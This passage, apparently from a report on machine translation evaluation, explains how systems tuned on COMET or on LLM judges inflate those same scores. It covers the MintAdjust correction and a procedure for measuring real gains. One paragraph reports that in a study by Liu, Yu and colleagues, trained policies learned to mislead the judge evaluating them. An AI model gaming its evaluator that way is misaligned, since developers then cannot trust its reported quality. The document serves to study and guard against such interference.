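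Interference can also be hard to avoid. The organisers published CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data to help teams filter it, then used a larger CometKiwi model as part of AutoRank. By filtering with the published scores, a team could have tuned its system towards AutoRank without running a metric itself.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They could have people evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair, and the others kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system tuned on the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that people would rate every system in the 2026 contest.

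### Correcting an inflated score

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* proposes a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference. For the Tower case, it works as follows:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose, such as Tower's greedy output.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
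3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score every system in the contest with the predicted COMET score instead of the real one.

If greedy translations with a certain combination of scores on other metrics usually have a COMET score of 85, the method assigns about 85 to a selected translation with the same combination, even if its actual COMET score is 88. The method needs no human ratings. But the predicted score will be too high if the other metrics are inflated too, and the correction will remove any real improvement that is reflected in COMET but not in the other metrics.

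The researchers tested it on pairs of systems that included Tower, using soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's system-level measure:

| Evaluator | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made no practical difference over all pairs. For pairs of strong systems, the gain was 0.007. There are about three such pairs in each of 11 languages, so correcting a single completely wrong ranking would add about 0.03, roughly four times that gain. The scores for strong systems are also low in absolute terms. A metric that rated all systems equally would get at least 0.5, and more if the raters were often unsure.

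COMET did slightly better than the metrics that had not been used to choose Tower's outputs, so replacing it with any one of them would not have helped. The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics, MintAdjust reached 0.851 over all pairs, and a simple average of the same metrics, scaled and computed segment by segment, reached 0.846. The researchers found this combination by trying several on the test data, so it needs checking on another contest.

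### One LLM judge for selection, training and grading

LLM judges have the same weakness. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* repeated the MBR experiment from Chinese into English with two language models trained to grade text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore:

| Translation chosen by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
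| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Choosing translations with either judge greatly raised that judge's score and slightly raised the other's, while COMET and chrF fell. A developer who used one judge to choose translations and the other to check them would have concluded that the translations had improved. No humans rated these translations, so the judges' scores could in principle have been right.

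The evidence on training is less direct. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, some policies learned to mislead the trusted judge used to evaluate them. That judge had also labelled the training data for the judges that rewarded the policies, so it influenced both the rewards and the final evaluation. Using a different judge for the final evaluation would not have solved the problem, because the same outputs also misled a benchmark's judge.

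Judges may also give higher scores to systems from their own model family. In an ambiguous example from WMT25, one entry was a version of Command A tuned for the contest, and one of the two judges was Command A itself. In Czech, both judges scored the tuned version higher than the original. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A scored the tuned version higher, by 77.8 to 75.8, but GPT-4.1 scored the original higher, by 80.0 to 75.4. When judges disagree like this, a team should have people compare the two versions before crediting the tuning with an improvement.

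### A procedure for measuring the gain

To measure improvement reliably, a developer first needs a record, kept from the start of the project, of every evaluator that influenced the system. It should include evaluators used to filter data, pick checkpoints, compare prompts, or label examples for a reward model. It should also include, as far as the developer can find out, evaluators that other people used on the base model or the training data.

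The developer then reserves an evaluator that is not on the list and differs from those on it in kind, base model and training data. A small set of human ratings helps check this choice. If two evaluators make unrelated errors, the correlation between them should be close to the product of their correlations with quality, as in the second row of the table for metrics A and B. Noise in the ratings makes the evaluators' errors look more closely related than they are, so the check is better for comparing candidates than for approving any one of them. The reserved evaluator should stay out of development, because repeatedly rejecting versions that it scores badly would make it another selection metric.

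To test for interference, the developer runs the system with and without the metric on the same inputs and calculates how much the metric's score and the reserved evaluator's score change for each input. Some disagreement between the two is normal. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph by every metric and divided each ranking into tenths. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart. To get a baseline, the developer also compares two versions of the system that differ for reasons unrelated to any metric. If disagreements in favour of the development metric are much more common than in that baseline, interference is likely.

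Most of the human ratings should go to the inputs where the evaluators disagree, but some should go to the rest, because two evaluators can share a mistake. Raters should compare the two versions blind, and the developer must weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that the evaluators disagree on 350 of 1,000 segments, and people rate 250 of those and 150 of the others. If the new version is worse by 0.6 points on the disputed segments and better by 0.5 on the rest, the overall change is

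0.35 × (−0.6) + 0.65 × 0.5 = +0.12

A plain average of the 400 ratings would give −0.19 and reverse the conclusion. If the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points on the disputed segments and 2 on the rest, the 400 ratings give an estimate as precise as about 530 ratings of randomly chosen segments would. The margin of error is still about 0.33 points, so the team could not yet claim an improvement. Confirming a gain as small as 0.12 would take more than 3,000 ratings and a larger test set.
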